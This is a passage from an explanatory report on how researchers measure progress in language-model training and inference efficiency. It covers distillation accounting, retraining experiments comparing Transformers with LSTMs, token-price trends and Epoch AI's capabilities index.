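These trends reflect better data as well as better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could not separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data. The problem is likely to be greater for studies that use benchmarks, since carefully chosen training data helps more with a science test than with predicting Wikipedia articles. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho suspects that data account for most of the measured progress. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay a great deal for the rest. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

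Counting only a distilled model's own training compute overstates the saving, because distillation depends on a larger model that also had to be trained. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train, which looks like a saving of more than thirtyfold. Together, though, the two models took 103% of BERT's compute. The 50-fold saving that Mertens and colleagues found among major developers has the same flaw. Their comparison ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result on that model's outputs, and the count leaves out the larger model.

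Whether to include the larger model's training compute depends on the question. If the question is how much compute a newcomer needs to reach an existing level of ability, the larger model can be left out because it has already been trained. Scher leaves it out for this reason, and argues that developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. This holds only if the newcomer has access to a suitable model. If the question is how much compute a developer would need to reach that level from nothing, the larger model's compute belongs in the total. A third option is to drop distilled models from the data, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did for their main estimate, but developers often do not disclose which models they distilled.

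Developers also train their models for the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks. The index Scher used includes tasks that require a model to use software tools over many steps, and Scher notes that almost nobody trained models for this two years earlier. Older models score badly partly because their developers had other aims, so the compute needed for a given score appears to fall faster than it would on a neutral test. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more doubt about fast progress, because training for benchmarks also improves performance on other tasks somewhat.

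The compute figures usually cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems, although post-training also improves the scores. Scher believes that post-training accounted for less than 10% of the compute for the vast majority of the models, with Grok 4 among the exceptions. Omitting that share would have little effect on a 16-fold trend, but the error grows as developers put more of their compute into post-training. The 2024 study has the opposite gap, because it measures how well models predict text and so misses most of what post-training achieves.

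Newer models may also use more compute when they answer. To check the trend, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about an eleventh of the training compute, which corresponds to a saving of nearly 50-fold per year. But the newer model also produced about seven times as many tokens during the tests, so the extra compute used to answer offset part of the saving in training. Scher considers this a minor concern because a single task usually costs so little. The reader who had objected to Grok 3 disagreed, at least for the harder tasks that people now pay for.

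### Similar figures for different things

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares three similar estimates of algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8 months. Dario Amodei guessed about 4-fold per year, a halving time of 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues derived a 3-fold yearly gain, or about 7.5 months, from the prices of running models. Byrnes argues that the three figures describe different things, though they seem to confirm one another, and that the first two are misleading.

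Byrnes follows Gundlach and colleagues in attributing most of the 8-month figure to a few old innovations whose benefits depend on scale. Amodei's rate of 4-fold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes does not believe algorithms improved that much and attributes the figure to counting some gains twice. Byrnes thinks models have become cheaper to run mostly because better and better large models are distilled into small ones. Byrnes roughly guesses that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, have brought only about a tenfold gain since 2018. Further gains came from data, methods for handling long texts, and more efficient code.

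One of several objections from readers was that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had many models of different sizes from the years after 2018, so the fit should have shown it if models with the same compute had stopped improving. Byrnes agreed that such models had improved a great deal, partly through better algorithms, and said that the dispute was about how much. It is therefore hard to dismiss the 8-month figure as purely a product of scaling. However, Ho accepts in his own review that growth in compute probably accounts for much of the measured gain, although he has doubts about experiments on such small models.

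Another objection was that Amodei had described the rate in 2025 and had not claimed it held for seven years. Byrnes replied that any plausible reading still implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over those seven years. That seems doubtful, since Amodei guessed the rate for one year and Byrnes inferred the earlier rates.

A third critic listed dozens of recent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a training method called Muon that might alone give a twofold gain. Gundlach answered that their study was meant to explain progress up to 2023. After the discussion, Byrnes raised the estimate for learning algorithms, which had been three- to fivefold, to tenfold.

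The same critic pointed to Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021 and which matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of their compute. The critic saw this as evidence of large gains from better methods. Byrnes thought it pointed to data, if anything, because the more efficient model was the older one. The comparison also clearly shows a difference between developers, and efficiency would appear to have worsened over time if a study included only these models.

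A reader also suggested that distillation can't explain a steady trend, because it brings a single jump, after which small and large models improve in step. Byrnes replied that a small model of fixed size gets better when it learns from a better large model, so the compute needed for a given score keeps falling as large models improve. The reader accepted this. Measured efficiency at low scores can therefore rise year after year because of spending on the largest models, even if nobody finds a better way to train a model from scratch.

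### The spread of estimates

The estimates in Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI range from 1.1- to 300-fold per year. They include 3-fold by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and 6-fold by Ho, Denain and colleagues. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He adds that the number might change from day to day.

Ho trusts "several times per year" more than any exact figure, because the results of different study designs are all consistent with rates of that size. This is reasonable, but the study designs share many weaknesses, such as uncounted compute and training aimed at benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements. Ho also finds the higher rates hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved 10-fold per year, DeepSeek-V3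 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two models' designs do not look that different. The rate may have been lower in the earlier years, or data may account for much of the gain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, later got a much lower figure, about 2.5-fold per year, by pooling one estimate from the prices of running models with three from training.

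| Source | Basis | Yearly saving | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Fitted law, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher | Cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold; overall view 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Fit with developer effects, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold | none per year |
| Ho's review | Judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
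| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

This spread comes partly from real disagreement and partly from differences in what is measured. Scher's lines follow the model that used the least training compute at each score, regardless of who made it or what it learned from. The fit by Mertens and colleagues measures the gains developers shared. Scher's number should be larger, and it is more relevant to how soon an existing ability will take little compute to reach, but it is of little use for predicting how much better the models trained with the most compute will become.

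Policy documents cite different parts of the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate that the compute needed for a fixed performance level falls 2- to 6-fold per year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites 3- to 60-fold per year and warns that people may eventually train dangerous models on hardware too small for anyone to monitor. Over three years, a 3-fold yearly reduction would cut the compute for such a model by a factor of 27, and a 60-fold reduction by a factor of 216,000.

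## Experiments that retrain old and new methods

Two models released a year apart usually differ in data, engineering and budget as well as in their algorithms. An experimenter can remove most of these differences by changing only one thing at a time and training models with the old and new methods on the same data until both reach the same score. If the experimenter tunes both methods equally well, any difference in the compute they need comes from the change.

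In 2020, Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy, with the same pictures and mostly the same settings. Better methods had cut the compute needed 44-fold over seven years, a period in which Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold gain from hardware. EfficientNet achieved the 44-fold reduction because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the pictures than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier model, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each took more than twice as much arithmetic, so it cut compute only 4.3-fold.

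Crediting the saving in compute to particular inventions was harder. One invention, batch normalisation, keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a later classifier, ShuffleNet, without it, the network did not learn at all. This probably means only that the rest of ShuffleNet depended on batch normalisation, although a literal reading would make the invention infinitely valuable.

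### Putting old parts into a new model

Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on language models. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They retuned the learning rate for each version and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

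| Newer method | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Other schedules | under 1.05 |
| Normalising before each step of a layer | Normalising afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |

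They also built a "Retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reversing the first four kinds of change together. The gains from these changes, measured separately, multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. Gundlach and colleagues compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of this effect is uncertain, because 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7.

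### A saving that grows with scale

These improvements are far too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues inferred from released models. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compared the modern Transformer with the older LSTM design at many scales between about 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP. In the latest revision of their paper, the fitted curves are

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

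LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

where *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute and 1.9 the loss that no method can remove. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that its advantage grows in proportion to C^0.39, since 0.093/0.067 is about 1.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

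The first version of the paper reported a 6.3-fold gain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold gain at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the revision changed to 7.9 and 29. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it is a scale-dependent innovation. By comparison, the changes from the Retro to the modern Transformer are nearly independent of scale, with exponents of 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.093 for the modern one. Even that small difference, if real, would roughly double the modern version's advantage as compute grew by another factor of 10⁷.

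The second scale-dependent change was a better balance between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more compute to make their models about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was correct and used it, rather than training models, to calculate how much compute the older advice would waste. The waste was almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP and a factor of about 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

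The first version extends all these curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP and estimates that models trained with that much compute were 21,400 times as efficient as an LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 846 and the better balance almost 10, which together make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.5. The revision extends the curves only to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget of a leading model in 2023, and finds a total gain of 3,360-fold, with 88% from the same two changes. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times as large, and better data and other untested improvements might explain the difference.

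### The Chicago experiment and the speedrun

A University of Chicago team tested some of the same components on small versions of GPT-2. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) combined three improvements that they expected to help at any scale: layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, which speeds up part of a Transformer's calculation by moving less data in and out of memory. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the team, gives a combined gain of about 3.5 on a model with 165 million parameters.

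The revised paper instead describes two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The combined gain was 3.48 on the smaller model and 1.80 on the larger. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team did not always train the models until they stopped improving. Still, the gain fell by about half when model size roughly doubled, so these results are poor evidence that the improvements work equally well at every scale.

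Sanderson and colleagues' way of counting compute is also doubtful. In one version of the experiment, they multiplied training steps by the share of the chip's capacity in use. FlashAttention raised that share from 11.3% to 15.0%, so it seemed to need more compute and got a gain of only 0.71 to 0.81. But it also shortened training from 330 minutes to 250. The share of capacity used multiplied by training time is nearly the same with and without FlashAttention, so FlashAttention did the same arithmetic faster, and its gain in FLOP should be about 1.

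The NanoGPT speedrun avoids this problem by measuring only time. The 2026 record of 95.2 seconds is about 28 times faster than the first, but not all of that gain came from better learning methods. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes mentions a 9% speed-up in 2024 that came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library used for training. The 28-fold gain therefore does not measure compute saved, and it applies to one small model.

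### How far the curves can be extended

Ho, writing for Epoch AI about the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, describes its method as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The evidence on LSTMs is even thinner than this suggests, because their slope comes from about a tenfold range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs of at least 10¹⁶ FLOP, and Ho notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. Even the 26-fold gain requires some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. The 3,360-fold gain requires much more, because the LSTM would need over 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

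In the revision, Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The range is narrower as a yearly rate, at 1.8- to 2.6-fold per year over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. When they did not fix the loss, the total gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this test is less reasonable because it also changes the losses they had measured.

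Poor tuning could distort the slopes too. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM settings from a 2017 study, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. One small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On their fitted LSTM curve, achieving the same improvement by scaling would take about eight times as much compute, a factor as large as the Transformer's entire advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP. They corrected this problem, but another setting might matter just as much at a larger scale, where they could not search as thoroughly.

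Other research gives mixed support for a difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, in which Transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs. They also cite a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that several designs, including one that combined an LSTM with a Transformer, improved at similar rates with more data. The Transformer's advantage probably grows with scale, but the estimate of its size at 10²² FLOP could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

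Gundlach and colleagues may also understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale, because they assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought points to two later studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Better data and useful abilities

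All these experiments on language models measure performance by loss, and the models are weak. A loss of 5.3 is equivalent to choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the speedrun's target. Loss is also a poor way to compare training datasets, because a model does best on text similar to its training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, used benchmark scores instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published set of training methods and a public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, compared with 3.7-fold for the same change in methods.

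If these gains were independent, they would multiply to a 44-fold gain when the newest text and methods were used together. The measured gain was 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As with the components of the Transformer, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores. However, additive effects on test scores don't guarantee that savings in compute will multiply.

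The result also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the 2019 text, probably because the tests consist mainly of questions in ordinary English. Programming tests might have favoured the Pile.

Careful selection of text may matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until not filtering works best. If that is right, the 12-fold gain would be smaller at the scale of leading models.

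Small experiments can also understate an innovation's value. Patel and Han argue that better methods mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, because they kept those runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP rarely has those problems, so removing the methods that prevent them does the model little harm.

None of the experiments covers post-training. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own successful attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed, and a very small model may never do so. Ho suspects that reasoning training would not have helped a model like GPT-2. If so, an experiment at that scale would show no gain from a method that has greatly improved larger models.

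### A different rate at every scale

The yearly rates of improvement in Gundlach and colleagues' results vary widely with the amount of compute. The table spreads each gain over the LSTM evenly across the years from 2012 to 2023.

| Transformer's training compute | Total gain | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9 | 1.2-fold | 44 months |
| about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 29 | 1.4-fold | 27 months |
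| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | 3,360 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |

The methods and dates are the same in every row, and only the scale differs, so a yearly rate means little without the scale.

Forethought makes a similar comparison with the figures from the first version. If developers had used 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025. Because they used more compute each year, it rose 21,400-fold. A university group that trains small models should expect a rate closer to the 155-fold figure. Most of that smaller gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

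## The price and computation of running a model at a fixed score

Developers of leading models often keep their training compute secret, but they publish their prices. They usually charge one price per token for the text a customer sends and a higher one for the text the model writes. Researchers can use these prices to study commercial models far larger than those in the retraining experiments, with the effects of post-training included. However, the prices are for inference compute, so they show how cheaply a finished model runs but not how cheaply a developer could train it.

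### From a token price to software efficiency

Getting from a price list to an estimate of software progress takes four steps:

1. Multiply the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the price per token, which gives the cost of running the test.
2. Find how fast this cost falls over time among models with the same score.
3. Divide by the yearly improvement in how much computing a dollar buys.
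4. Remove the effect of any change in profit margins.

What remains is the yearly fall in the computation a finished model needs to reach that score.

Token counts matter because customers also pay for a reasoning model's intermediate steps. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that these steps make up a median of 94.7% of the cost of a reasoning run. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of token use, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the length of reasoning models' outputs grows about fivefold per year. If the price per token fell to a fifth over the same year, the price per answer would not change.

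Profit margins are harder to account for because outsiders rarely know them. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that competition from DeepSeek-R1 shrank the premium that companies charged for reasoning, so customers paid less for the same computation. Competition lowers prices mostly through new models, since companies seldom cut the price of one already on sale. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the price of a given level of capability falls 71% per year, while the prices of versions that stay on the market fall only 14%. A company can still accept a thinner margin when it prices a new model.

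### About threefold per year after hardware

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, carried out all four steps, and theirs is the 3-fold figure that Byrnes compared with two estimates of algorithmic progress. They took archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always choosing the cheapest provider, and combined them with Epoch AI's records of scores and token counts. The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, a set of mock papers for the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering. For each benchmark they fitted

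ln P = β₀ + β₁ ln(S/(1 − S)) + β₂t

where *P* is the cost of running the test, *S* the score as a fraction and *t* the date in years. The cost of a given score falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) each year.

To limit the effect of profit margins, they made a separate estimate for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They also assumed that hardware of a given performance becomes 30% cheaper each year, so they divided the yearly factor by 1/0.7, or 1.43.

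| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after hardware | 90% interval after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 to 7.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | too few models | – | – |

On AIME, the 11.7-fold yearly fall in price splits into factors of 3.3 from software, 1.43 from hardware and a remaining 2.5, which would be the effect of competition. The same calculation for GPQA Diamond leaves a factor of only 1.15 for competition. This difference is odd, because a company charges the same price per token whichever test a customer runs. It may come from noise, or from open-weight models improving more slowly in mathematics. For SWE-bench Verified, the 90% interval for the yearly fall, before adjusting for hardware, runs from a factor of 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen.

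The figures in the table cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Without this filter, the hardware-adjusted factor for open-weight models drops to 1.9 on the AIME papers and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, where a factor below 1 would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers build many models for other purposes, such as speed, and that customers who care about cost will choose the cheapest model that is good enough. This is a fair reason to use the filter, but it also favours a falling price trend, because later models must beat more earlier ones to stay in the data. Even if companies set prices at random around an unchanging average, the lowest price so far would keep falling as more models came out. The threefold figure therefore applies to the cheapest models at each level, not to typical ones.

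Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study of energy use in which Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after accounting for hardware. If that gain covers the full two years, it is only about 1.8-fold per year, which supports a lower estimate.

### New scores get cheaper fastest

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, had reported much faster declines. They tracked the cheapest model that reached each of many scores on six benchmarks, much as Scher later did with training compute. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. These prices are per token and not adjusted for hardware or margins, and the data exclude reasoning models.

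The fastest trend in the data is for matching the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on GPQA Diamond. The price of the cheapest model that could do so fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. A line fitted to just four models gives a rate of decline of roughly 900-fold per year.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting tokens and partly to studying a later period, which leaves out the rapid early progress of a new technology. Both explanations are doubtful for the models that Cottier and colleagues studied. When they checked six trends against the full cost of running the tests, the largest difference was between 400-fold and 200-fold. When they dropped all data from before 2024, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold, so a later starting date should have given Gundlach and colleagues a faster decline,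 unless prices fell much more slowly in 2025. The third explanation, that Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, seems more convincing.

The most recent figures come from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives yearly declines of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

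The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. The cost falls 75-fold per year at first, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. This would explain much of the variation in the older studies. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, which models had reached most recently, and a 1.7-fold yearly fall for the lowest. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

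In one of their examples, the early fall in price was 725-fold. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025, and just under 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. (They name the earlier model as o3 but give the release date of the smaller o3-mini.) Costs do not always fall this steadily. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast…* (2026) notes that the cost of a given score on FrontierMath changed little from 2025 until mid-2026, and then dropped sharply.

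The 13-fold figure is a fall in dollar prices, so it can't be compared directly with estimates of software progress. Dividing it by 1.43 for hardware leaves about 9. Dividing again by a competition factor of either 1.15 or 2.5 leaves 7.9 or 3.6. The conversion is rough because those factors come from an earlier period and other data. One reader of the summary also objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors pay part of the bill. A constant subsidy would not affect the trend, but a growing one would look like software progress.

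### Spending more on training to save on running

A developer can make a model cheaper to run, even without a more efficient training method, by making it smaller and training it on more text. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a smaller model takes less computation and costs less to use. The extra training text can make up for its smaller size.

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues quantifies this trade. If both of its exponents are taken to be 1/3 for simplicity, training to a given loss takes the least compute when the terms for model size and data are equal. Halving the number of parameters from that point multiplies the size term by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. To keep the loss the same, the data term must shrink to 0.74 of its former value, which requires 1/0.74³, or about 2.5, times as many tokens.

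| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 14 | 3.6 | 1/4 |
| 1/8 | no amount is enough | – | – |

Halving a model's size halves the compute needed for each future answer, and the smaller model needs only about 23% more training compute to reach the same loss. Training takes six operations per parameter and token, and use takes two, so the smaller model saves compute overall once it has processed about 1.4 times as many tokens for its users as the larger model would have needed for training. Halving the size again requires a much larger increase in training compute, and a model an eighth of the original size cannot reach the same loss.

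The investment firm a16z wrote in 2024 that training on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' results recommend was a major reason why small models had improved. This looks like a step backwards if progress is measured by the training compute needed to reach a fixed loss, which rises, but it is progress if measured by the compute needed to run a model at that loss, which falls.

Distillation has a similar effect, since a developer trains a large model to produce a small one that takes little compute to run. Leaving out the large model's compute exaggerates the saving in training, but the saving in use is real. Mixture-of-experts models also take less compute to run than ordinary models of the same size.

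For these reasons, a figure for inference efficiency cannot simply be used as a figure for training efficiency. Growth models of AI research must include both, because inference efficiency determines how many copies of a model a company can run.

Developers can also let a model reason for longer instead of training it more. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that this is often more efficient for tasks the model can already solve with enough inference compute. More reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new tasks, but it does this largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs well, so it tends to raise inference costs too.

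### Cheaper tokens, dearer answers

The price per token and the cost per solved task can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, an old model costs $10 per million tokens and a new one costs $2. Both attempt the same 100 tasks, the new model once with short answers and once with long reasoning.

| | Tokens per task | Total cost | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
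| Old model | 2,000 | $2.00 | 50 | 4.0 cents |
| New model, short answers | 3,000 | $0.60 | 50 | 1.2 cents |
| New model, long reasoning | 20,000 | $4.00 | 80 | 5.0 cents |

The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the cost per solved task at the old score of 50 has fallen only 3.3-fold because the new model writes more. A customer who wants the best available score pays 25% more per solved task than before. Long reasoning solves 30 more tasks than short answers for an extra $3.40, or about 11 cents per additional task.

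Real models can also use more tokens without solving anything new. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) looked at software tasks that a model solved at every reasoning-effort setting. The average cost of those tasks still rose with each higher setting. For GPT-5.6 Luna it rose 13.6-fold, though the model solved only four of the 113 tasks at every setting. Reasoning made up at most 15% of the cost in these tests. Most of the cost came from input tokens, the text the model read as it worked.

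In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared the price per token with the price per completed task across the market. Adjusted for quality, the price per token roughly halved each year, but Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. The quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but changed the yearly rate of decline in the price per token by two-thirds.

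### Rising costs at the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks. It rose 3- to 18-fold per year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. To show how both can happen, they give the example of inference becoming ten times cheaper while a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

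Some of the apparent progress on benchmarks therefore comes from spending more on each answer. On the overall trend for the models that offered the best value, a score of 50% on GPQA Diamond would rise to about 79% after a year, but only to about 66% if the cost of the test were held fixed. Higher spending mattered less on the other two benchmarks, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of inference. These trends are rough because each benchmark has only five to seven record-holding models.

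Once a developer has paid to train a model, customers still pay for inference every time they use it, so expensive reasoning could keep the newest abilities out of reach for most people. Epoch AI argues that this may not last, because the cost of any given ability falls quickly. In December 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on a run of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. If the price fell at the average rate of 13-fold per year, the same performance would cost about $230 per task after one year and $18 after two, although the FrontierMath results suggest that prices can be slow to start falling.

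## Measuring what the best models can newly do

All the reductions in compute described so far are for scores that some model had already reached. A new ability has no earlier compute figure to compare against, and it needs its own test, which will probably saturate soon.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, is a typical case. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, when the exam came out in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get past 93% without cheating. GPT-4 gained 42.5 points over GPT-3, and GPT-4.1 gained 3.8 over GPT-4, but nobody can tell from these figures whether progress slowed or scores were nearing the exam's ceiling.

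A harder test gives scores room to rise again, but there is no obvious way to decide whether going from 2% to 10% on a set of research-level problems is more or less progress than going from 44% to 86% on MMLU.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, which gives every model an ability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score is

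score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from near zero to near 100% as ability increases.

This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 2. One model is tested only on the easy benchmark and scores 88%, which corresponds to an ability of 2. Another is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 27%, which corresponds to an ability of 2.5. The second model is better, although its score is much lower. The comparison works only if enough other models have been tested on both benchmarks to establish how much harder the second one is.

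Nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so a program estimates them together with the abilities and slopes. Ho, Denain and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The program starts with all abilities and difficulties at zero and adjusts them, along with the slopes, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change any prediction, so the researchers fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0. Stretching the whole scale would not change the predictions either, so they also fixed WinoGrande's slope at 1.

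To make the index easier to read, Epoch AI rescales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The two models are 0.84 apart in the original units, so one original unit is about 24 points. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gain of 24 points multiplies the odds of success by *e*, or about 2.7, which would take a model from 50% to 73%. The effect is larger on a benchmark with a steeper slope.

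The zero of this scale is arbitrary, so a model with 165 points is not 10% more capable than one with 150. The distances between models also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. On the S-shaped curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88% on every benchmark. A slightly different curve might fit the scores about as well, and would stretch some distances and shrink others while leaving most of the ranking unchanged.

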